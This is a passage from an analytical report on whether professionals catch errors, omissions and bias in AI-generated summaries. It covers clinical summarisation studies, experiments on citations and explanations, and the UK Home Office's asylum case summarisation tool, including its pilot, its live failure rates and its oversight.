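Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 summaries with the source in front of them. They highlighted important content that each summary had left out, then edited the summary. They saw CARE's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random.

Without the flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4 per cent of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. With the flags, they highlighted 60.3 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The paper's headline figure of 79.0 per cent also includes omissions that CARE flagged but the clinicians did not highlight. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without the flags.

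The clinicians highlighted 52.2 per cent of the sentences that CARE had flagged as omissions. The trial did not record whether they considered and rejected the rest or overlooked them. When GPT-5 assessed the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without the flags, so there is little sign here that the flags improved the finished summaries. The trial used an earlier version of CARE, and a newer one might do better.

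The 50.4 per cent is probably low partly because people disagree about what matters, so a careful reader may find more than half of what a summary omits. Only 15.2 per cent of the clinicians' own highlights matched an omission that GPT-5 had labelled. Without the flags, one clinician found 70 per cent of the labelled omissions and another found 20 per cent.

The clinicians also had a harder task than a caseworker who reads the interview, because they had to work out which sentences were missing from the summary.

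### Bias that shows only across cases

Some omissions look harmless in any one summary and form a pattern only across many. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a study from the London School of Economics, looked for such a pattern using descriptions of 617 older people's needs, written by social workers for a London council. A language model copied each description, changing only the person's gender. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

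Any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the summarising model. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in themes or wording. Google's Gemma used about 5 per cent more words about physical health for men. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

The paired summaries show how this could affect someone's care. Gemma described one man as a 78-year-old with a "complex medical history". It described a 78-year-old woman "living alone in a town house" when given the same record with the gender swapped. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

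To check whether Gemma had invented illnesses for the men, Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented ones, so the differences came mainly from omitting women's conditions or describing them vaguely. A social worker could follow every citation in the woman's summary and find nothing wrong. They would notice the bias only by comparing her summary with that of an otherwise identical man, and real caseloads don't contain such matched pairs.

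Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024, and the records were only 200 to 500 words long. Newer models may behave differently. The study also did not test whether social workers who read these summaries would have offered women less care.

### Which views this helps and hurts

Omissions are the strongest objection to the view that checkable sources are enough. Its defenders could add links from important source passages to the summary, with a warning where the summary leaves a passage out. CARE's highlights are a version of this. But the reader then has to trust the software's choice of important passages, and can't verify that choice by clicking on the passages it selected.

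The evidence for relying on tested error rates is mixed. A council needs tests to discover gender bias, because only a tester can swap the gender in hundreds of records. However, a tester who counts omissions with an ordinary automated checker will miss most of them and may report a reassuringly low rate. A professional relying on that rate would need to know whether the testers had first listed what mattered in the source.

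Knowing how the software works helps less. The instruction in the asylum example was a clue to what might be missing. But Gemma and Llama 3 treated the same records differently, and a social worker who knew which model they were using would have learned nothing about its bias until someone tested it. Checking a list of facts against a summary requires no knowledge of the model.

The view best supported here is that the professional must read the original, at least for documents on which a decision depends. Reading the original offers less protection when people use summaries to choose which documents to open. Going by the summaries, a social worker with forty new referrals might first open the file of a man with a complex medical history and leave the file of a woman in a town house until the following week.

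## Whether citations and explanations help people catch errors

Unlike omissions, fabrications and distortions appear in the summary itself, where a reader might notice them. The four views also disagree about what helps readers do so. People who think checkable sources are enough expect citations to help, while others expect more from explanations. Most experiments on this use questions with one right answer instead of summaries, so that researchers can tell exactly when someone has accepted a mistake. The "explanation" is usually text that a model writes to support its answer, whether or not it matches how the model got there.

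### Explanations and sources for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented AI system called Theta, shown alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both explanation and links. Participants saw each of these four formats twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, but were not told that half the answers were wrong. The table shows the share of participants who answered correctly.

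| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers from Theta, an AI system, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources alone helped in both cases, but when Theta was wrong, people given both sources and explanations did hardly better than people given neither.

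Even with sources alone, more than two thirds of people accepted a wrong answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people had got wrong in an earlier test, so Theta's mistakes looked plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

Which display leads to the most correct decisions depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta were right a proportion *a* of the time, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the percentage of correct answers would be:

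- 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*) with sources alone
- 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*) with an explanation and sources

The two totals are equal when *a* is about 0.57. If Theta were right 95 per cent of the time, people would score about 71 per cent with sources alone and 77 per cent with both. A hospital that compared only these totals would choose the display that made its staff worse at catching mistakes. It would also overlook that someone who accepted every answer would score 95 per cent.

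Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the example about Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means Brazil has roughly half the continent's people. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. The asylum summary contains no contradiction, so the caseworker would not have had this kind of clue.

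### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment found the same problem with explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people who do small online tasks for pay to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were false, and their writers had tried to make them hard to check.

One group of 16 people saw only the claims, and a second also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw an explanation in which ChatGPT used those paragraphs to argue that the claim was true or false. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw the paragraphs and the single explanation together. ChatGPT, then running on the now obsolete GPT-3.5, reached the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation was right, even for the groups that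 didn't see it.

| What people saw with the claim | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Across all the claims, people scored 73 per cent with the paragraphs and 74 per cent with the explanation, and the explanation took them 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance.

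Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, but they did worse than with a single explanation when its verdict was right. ChatGPT could make a convincing case for a false claim. One claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for wins. ChatGPT repeated this in its argument for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against, so readers could not tell from the arguments alone which was right.

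Adding the paragraphs to a wrong explanation raised the score from 35 to 43 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. Kim and colleagues' larger experiment confirms the danger of explanations and gives better evidence that sources can help, particularly without an explanation.

### Averages across many experiments

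*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. Adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's output made no significant difference.

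The results depended much more on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

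Most of the AI in those experiments did not generate text. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, the overall pattern was the same. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

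The finding on explanations has changed. In the new analysis, they are associated with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory, since experiments that include explanations may differ in other ways too. Explanations could also produce these gains without helping people catch errors. If an AI is usually right, persuading people to follow it more often will raise their scores, as the calculation for Theta shows.

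### How often people open citations

Sources can help directly only if people open them. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants opened at least one link in about 26 per cent of the tasks that offered links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2 per cent if they hadn't, so most answers were wrong either way. Some of the difference may be because more careful people open more links.

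People seem to open sources even less often in everyday use. According to The Decoder, the Pew Research Center tracked nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a source inside it 1 per cent of the time. Many of those searches probably had little at stake. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and the students still did little checking. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students clicked on only about 12 per cent of them.

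People's own reports suggest much more checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95 per cent said they verified answers at least some of the time. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of references that don't exist, also included a survey, in which 86.7 per cent of respondents said they verified citations but 41.5 per cent admitted to risky practices. The researchers caution that such answers may reflect what people think they ought to do. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors open the citations in summaries should therefore measure it instead of asking them.

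The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment also led to real and mostly accurate pages. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web and found that 30.6 per cent distorted their sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports much lower rates of unfaithful citation: 6.4 per cent when models relied on search snippets and 2.3 per cent when they read more deeply. The studies used different tests, so the true rate for any one product could be far from all of these figures.

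Unreliable websites are less of a problem when an AI summarises a patient's record, but its citations can still mislead. *VERGE* (2026) describes software that extracts possible symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes and then verifies them. The main error the software caught was a genuine quotation attached to the wrong finding. A doctor who glanced at the citation would see real words from the record and might not check whether they supported the finding.

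### Doctors who have to approve the text

Doctors who must approve a report have more reason to check it than volunteers have to check an answer about Brazil. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were keeping to their treatment. The software placed charts of the patient's data beside the sentences they supported, so the physicians could check each claim as they read it.

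Physicians edited an estimated 8.3 per cent of the drafts' content, raised one minor concern and found no safety-critical problem. They rated the drafts 4.86 on average, where 5 meant as good as their own reports. But their average rating for time saved was 4.79, where 5 meant no difference from writing the report themselves.

Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". Physicians remain responsible for the whole report, so they have to check all of it, however accurate the draft is. This is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it. It had no comparison group, and its finding on time comes from ratings instead of timed reviews. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so the pilot can't show how many the physicians would have caught. If the explanation is right, a better model would not save much time, because the physicians would still read every line.

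Other research on clinicians also shows that reviewing a draft takes work. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. It also cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, so professionals can evidently catch many errors when they look. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often looks wrong on the page.

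*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In hospital pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

### What people ask for

For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (November 2026) surveyed 400 people in several countries: 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers. Each person chose the three features they would find most useful in a given situation. For a low-stakes request, all three groups favoured sources, explanations and confidence levels. Among ordinary users, the share who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12 per cent for the low-stakes request to 44 per cent for a health question.

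Only 28 per cent of ordinary users said that current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders. Ordinary users saw a wider gap between importance and availability for confidence levels than for any other feature.

Warren and colleagues tested whether confidence levels and source labels help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. One wrong answer gave a starting dose for the blood-pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. People who saw a high confidence level gave slightly higher ratings than people who saw a low one, whether the answer was right or wrong. Source labels made no significant difference, but participants couldn't open the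 sources because they saw only a screenshot.

Confidence levels also meant different things to the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed. Some thought "85 per cent" was the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to check it themselves.

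The table compares the ordinary users' choices for the health question with the effects that Kim et al. and Warren et al. measured. The figures for sources and explanations compare an answer with only that feature to an answer with neither.

| Feature | Users who chose it | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 74% | 6 points more correct answers | 10 points more correct answers |
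| Explanation | 66% | 11 points more correct answers | 5 points fewer correct answers |
| Limits on use | 44% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Confidence level | 39% | High level slightly raised perceived accuracy | High level slightly raised perceived accuracy |

People wanted explanations almost as much as sources, although explanations made them worse at catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources scored 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Responses with sources but no explanations scored lower, but participants rated the right answers (4.45) above the wrong ones (3.90). A supplier that designed its summaries to satisfy users would probably add explanations, and those users might be pleased but miss more errors.

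### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps people catch errors seems to depend mostly on whether they can test it against something outside the model. When Si and colleagues gave participants a wrong explanation without passages, those who weren't misled most often said it was because the explanation contradicted itself. When participants also had the passages, they mostly relied on those. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify an answer. If an explanation is fluent and consistent but comes without passages, readers can test it only against their own knowledge.

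Checking also has to be easy enough that people will do it. The ten Wikipedia paragraphs came to about 1,900 words, so reading them all in two and a half minutes would have required a speed of about 750 words a minute. Most people must have skimmed, using the keywords that the software highlighted. Kim and colleagues' links led to whole web pages. A citation that opened a patient's record at the right sentence would take far less effort to check, and doctors might use it more often than these participants used the links.

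Software can also guide how readers check a summary. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that the level of detail at which software displayed a model's uncertainty changed how often people followed links or searched the web. With one of the displays, people checked outside sources less when the model was right than when it was wrong. *VERGE* found that its model's uncertainty reflected real ambiguity in the notes, and suggests that it is better suited to choosing claims for a second review than to correcting them automatically. A similar signal might mark "14 March" as worth checking, because the interview is ambiguous about the date.

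Expertise helps people catch some errors more than others. A doctor would probably notice that the labetalol dose was wrong without opening a source, while most of Warren and colleagues' participants could not have known. But a doctor can't know from training whether yesterday's scan showed a moderate or a severe narrowing of a valve.

The participants also had different reasons to spend time checking. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 however carefully they worked, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The physicians in Zhang and colleagues' study were responsible for what a patient would read. Experiments with paid volunteers may therefore underestimate how much professionals check, though a busy doctor may behave more like the volunteers.

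### From single answers to summaries

These findings apply most directly to distortions. If a summary says "severe" where the cardiology note says "moderate", a doctor can see the error by opening the note. The experiments give good reason to think that the doctor is more likely to catch it with a link to the note than with a paragraph explaining why the condition is severe.

Summaries are also harder to check than single answers. Theta gave one answer at a time, and half of its answers were wrong. In the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues tested, fewer than 2 per cent of sentences contained a hallucination. A doctor who had opened forty citations and found them all correct might reasonably stop before reaching the wrong one, and none of the experiments with single questions tested this. The doctor also has to choose which citations to open. If she opened a quarter of them at random,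 she would miss a particular wrong statement three times out of four.

Someone who catches an error also has to correct it. Most of these experiments asked yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically gave the right one. A caseworker who realises that a date in a summary is wrong still has to find the right date in the interview.

The findings apply least to omissions. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot in which staff used the tool on 62 patients' charts. They gave high scores for citing sources in 85 per cent of cases but negative scores for thoroughness in 45 per cent, so summaries with good citations could still be incomplete. Even CARE's flags for missing sentences brought only a small and uncertain improvement.

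In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed to judge about one claim in five, a gap similar to an omission. People who relied on the paragraphs, or on explanations written from them, did worse on those claims. For example, one participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, despite finding only a couple of tours in the paragraphs and nothing about the number eleven.

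## Whether a summary meant as advice stays advice

A missing fact or a wrong date does much less harm if the professional reads the original before deciding. Organisations that introduce AI summaries often rely on this, describing the summary as an aid and saying that a person still considers all the evidence. The third point on which the four views differ is whether people keep using summaries this way once the tool is part of their daily work.

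The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool is unusually well documented, because the department published an evaluation of its pilot and campaigners later obtained some results from live use.

### The Home Office pilot

The tool condenses interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), it helps caseworkers familiarise or refamiliarise themselves with a case, but does not and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process.

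The department ran the pilot in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The caseworkers logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. This implies an average of about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it.

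Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the follow-up survey. The second phase produced six replies, which the Home Office left out of its analysis. In the first survey, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if the figure comes from the same survey.

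The summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and said they could revisit the choice. A caseworker who wanted to confirm "14 March" would have had to search the transcript for it, and some interviewees said this was why they saved very little time.

### What the pilot could show about decisions

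The Home Office checked whether the tool affected decisions by reviewing a sample from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality assessments. Similar proportions passed, and none of the recorded reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The department concluded that the tool had not made decisions better or worse.

The pilot was too small to support that conclusion. In Tuckett (2026), *An inspection of asylum casework*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration later calculated that 54 per cent of decisions in the main asylum units were satisfactory. If the rate without the tool was the same, reviewers assessing all 429 logged cases would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall only if the tool had lowered the rate to about 38 per cent. They reviewed only a sample, so they could have missed an even larger fall.

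Calibre is also an uncertain measure. The inspectors calculated 54 per cent, but the Home Office's analysis of the same 12 months gave 62 per cent, and Tuckett could not reconcile the two figures.

No recorded reason mentioned the tool, but that isn't reassuring either. A reviewer who noticed that a refusal ignored statement 5 would probably record a failure to consider evidence, and might be unable to tell that the caseworker had taken the date from a summary.

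The pilot's most serious limit is that specialists had already removed the summaries they considered faulty. It therefore compared ordinary decisions with decisions made using approved summaries, so its result can't be applied to a service in which most summaries reach caseworkers unchecked.

The Home Office also asked interviewees about over-reliance, and none thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But people can greatly overstate their own checking, as the surveys on citations suggest.

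### The rollout and the 203 checked summaries

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The next day the minister responsible, Norris, told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). The week before, when a member of Parliament asked about error rates, Norris had given the pilot's figures of 9 and 23 per cent.

In October 2026 the Open Rights Group, the campaign group that had commissioned the legal opinion on the tool, published its own findings in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The group had spent six months collecting parliamentary answers, ministerial letters and replies to freedom of information requests. It found that the tool runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 model; that applicants are not told about the tool; and that Home Office specialists had checked only about 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between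 April and July.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results of those checks, which the Home Office gave in reply to a freedom of information request. Specialists checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed, 45 (22 per cent) failed, and 19 have no reported result. Summaries that fail, or that a specialist flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 that had one, 30 failed it. If the 19 without a result were the flagged ones, 64 summaries should have had a second review, so perhaps eight were still waiting.

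Counting only failures at the second review gives 30 out of 203, or about 15 per cent. The Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes Open Rights Group's view that both rates are significantly higher than the pilot's 9 per cent.

The figure of 0.3 per cent is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The calculation instead uses the roughly 70,000 cases the department handled in those four months. If the tool summarised only 20,000 interviews, specialists checked 1 per cent of them.

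The precision of the estimated failure rate depends much more on the sample's size than on its share of all summaries. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first review runs from about 17 to 28 per cent, whether the tool wrote 20,000 summaries or 70,000. The small share still matters because specialists checked every summary before it reached the caseworker in the pilot, and now almost every summary arrives without that check.

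### Whether the tool has become less accurate

The 22 per cent and the 9 per cent measure different things. In the pilot, missing information was enough for specialists to remove a summary. In the current test, which Illingworth quotes from the Home Office, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score doesn't make it fail.

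So the current test is more lenient about omissions, though a specialist might still fail a summary if a serious gap made it useless for orientation. It is stricter about usefulness, since an accurate summary that doesn't help orient anyone now fails but might have passed in the pilot. These differences could raise or lower the rate, so nobody can tell from the published figures whether the tool has become worse.

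The figures are worrying even without the comparison. Specialists judged that more than one in five of the sampled summaries failed the Home Office's own standard at the first review, and at least one in seven failed it at the second. The constructed asylum summary would probably have passed, because it is consistent with the interview and orients the reader well.

### Who checks that caseworkers read the transcript

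The Home Office's main defence is that caseworkers still read everything. Norris pointed to its quality checks, which include a question about whether the caseworker considered every document submitted with the claim. The department has also set up an inbox for reporting errors. Illingworth reports that it has ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

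The quality checks cover few decisions. Tuckett gives the target for routine sampling as 2 per cent. The checks also examine the decision, not the summary. A reviewer can see whether a refusal discusses the interview, but often cannot tell whether the caseworker read the transcript or only a summary of it.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, June 2026), a briefing for Parliament by a campaigner at the Open Rights Group and a colleague at SOAS University of London, states that caseworkers do not have to verify AI outputs against the original material. This and the minister's statement could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a caseworker can read all the evidence without comparing the summary with it. For example, a caseworker who read the transcript on Monday and wrote the refusal from the summary on Thursday would have followed the minister's rule.

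The borders inspector (ICIBI) has not yet examined the tool in live use. Its inspection ended in December 2025, before the rollout, and only 6 of the 252 caseworkers who answered its survey had used the tool. The Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to request an inspection of both of its AI tools, but ICIBI's plan for 2026–27, drawn up before the group's October findings, does not include one.

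Tuckett describes the conditions in which caseworkers now use the tool. In the survey, 84 per cent said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86 per cent disagreed that their targets were at the right level. Inspectors also found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in decision letters and interviews, although the department does not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but the cases show that a rule about AI use is poor evidence of what staff actually do.

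### Where the 23 minutes came from

Ministers say that the tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers read all the evidence. The pilot measured that saving while caseworkers were reviewing transcripts. If they read the whole transcript with or without the tool, it is not obvious where the saving came from.

A summary could save time without replacing the record, so Illingworth is too quick to conclude that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces it. Caseworkers may review the same transcript more than once, and many also conducted the interview themselves. In Tuckett's survey, 73 per cent said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer goes on to decide the claim. Such a caseworker may mainly need a reminder, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. The summary could also save caseworkers from writing their own notes,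 or help them read the transcript faster because they would already know what the claim was about.

The average times, 72 minutes for the comparison group and 49 for the tool's users, don't show whether the tool's users read the whole transcript. Suppose a transcript has 50 pages of 250 words and a caseworker reads 250 words a minute, so one full reading takes 50 minutes. The comparison group would then have read the transcript once and spent 22 minutes rereading particular passages, while the tool's users would have read it once and reread almost nothing. But if one full reading takes 72 minutes, someone who finishes in 49 has skipped about a third of the transcript or skimmed it.

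The complaints about missing references are weak evidence for the more worrying answer. The caseworkers who said they saved little time were presumably trying to trace statements back to the transcript. If so, most of the time saved went to people who weren't doing that. This is only an inference from a few interviews, and a log of which pages people opened would be much better evidence.

Part of the saving may not be real. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the comparison group was small. Removing the faulty summaries may also have left the test group with easier cases, if the model made more mistakes on long or confusing interviews.

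Even the innocent answer has a drawback. In the asylum example, the court document gives the caseworker a reason to recheck the date of arrest. If they check the summary instead of the transcript, they find "14 March" with no sign of doubt. They may have forgotten statement 5, even if they read it a month earlier or heard the applicant say it.

The department's overall figures don't show the saving either. EIN reports that the Open Rights Group found about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and a 29 per cent longer average time from interview to decision. Staffing and the mix of cases affect both numbers, so they don't show that the tool slows anyone down, but they make it hard to claim that the tool speeds up decisions for applicants.

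### How people come to rely on advice

The Home Office's rule assumes that people who have the original in front of them will be guided by it. Experiments with medical images give reason to doubt this. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, including an experiment on automation bias in mammography.

In experiments of this kind, researchers control when the advice is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

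| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every radiologist could see the mammogram, and reading mammograms was their job. Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. This matters for asylum casework because Tuckett found that caseworkers typically left after about 11 months, so many of those using the tool will be fairly new.

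Unlike a suggested rating, a plain summary gives no verdict. An omission from a summary is more like the AI failing to mark a cancer, and Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when that happened. A caseworker who reads the summary first might similarly pass over a doubt in the transcript because the summary gave them no reason to look for it. That would weaken the protection that reading the original is supposed to provide, though nobody seems to have tested this with asylum interviews.

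Training may not prevent this. In another trial in the review, wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy. When a member of Parliament asked what training asylum caseworkers received, the minister cited a general package called "AI for all", according to Alsherif and Deen.

These experiments show that advice can influence people immediately. Drift over months is harder to study, because working conditions change too. The nearest evidence in the review comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After doctors began using AI routinely, the rate at which they found adenomas without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This was a single before-and-after study, so something other than the AI may explain the fall. If the AI did cause it, a caseworker used to summaries might also become worse at reading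 transcripts, and so be less prepared for cases where a summary is not enough.

Professionals don't always rely on AI advice. In a randomised trial of written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians with access apparently left much of its advice unused. As with the mammograms, they had the original material in front of them, so access to the original does not by itself determine how much weight people give the advice.

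Reliance is not always harmful. A Swedish trial assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI support, the reading workload was 44 per cent lower, and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0. Sánchez adds that the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse. The researchers accepted that people would do less of the reading and measured what happened to the patients. The Home Office has not published a large trial of whether caseworkers can safely read less, and such a trial would contradict its position that its tool replaces nothing.

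### Signs that a summary has entered the decision

An organisation can check whether its staff still treat summaries as advice by looking at records of their work. The same records would help a court decide whether someone "draws strongly" on an output.

Time is the easiest thing to record. If a transcript takes 50 minutes to read and was open for ten, the caseworker has not read it in full, but having it open for an hour is little evidence that they have. Comparing times across cases is more informative. People who read transcripts should take much longer over 60 pages than over 20. If they take about the same time over both, they are probably working from the summaries, which are likely to differ much less in length.

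A log of the sources opened can show which pages someone looked at and when. The order in which they opened the pages matters as much as how many they opened. Suppose the court document reached the file on 3 June and the caseworker drafted the refusal on 5 June without reopening the interview. They may have read every page in May, but they did not check the applicant's words again after the date became important. It would also be a warning if people opened pages only when a summary referred to them, because the summary would then determine which evidence they looked at.

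Edits show whether staff are finding mistakes. Specialists failed 45 of 203 summaries, so caseworkers who compared summaries with transcripts should find faults regularly. Yet Illingworth reports that the inbox for errors received only seven reports in four months. Voluntary reporting always misses a lot, and a caseworker who spots a bad summary may ignore it. A correction button beside the summary would give better data. If staff then corrected 1 per cent of summaries while specialists failed 15 per cent, staff would be missing most faults or deciding they weren't worth correcting.

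The wording of the decision is more direct evidence, especially when it repeats a mistake in the summary. If the figure is nine days in the interview but nine weeks in both the summary and the refusal, the caseworker almost certainly took it from the summary. Similar phrases aren't enough, because two people describing the same arrest will often choose the same words.

An auditor can't trace an omission through copied wording, but can look for its effect across many cases. The auditor would list material facts that appear in the transcripts but not in the summaries, then count how often the decisions mention them. For comparison, other caseworkers would decide similar claims without a summary. If they mentioned 40 of every 100 such facts and caseworkers with the tool mentioned 25, the summaries' omissions would be affecting the reasons given in decisions. This test could detect reliance that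 the other records miss, because a caseworker can spend an hour on the transcript, open every page, and still write the refusal from the summary.
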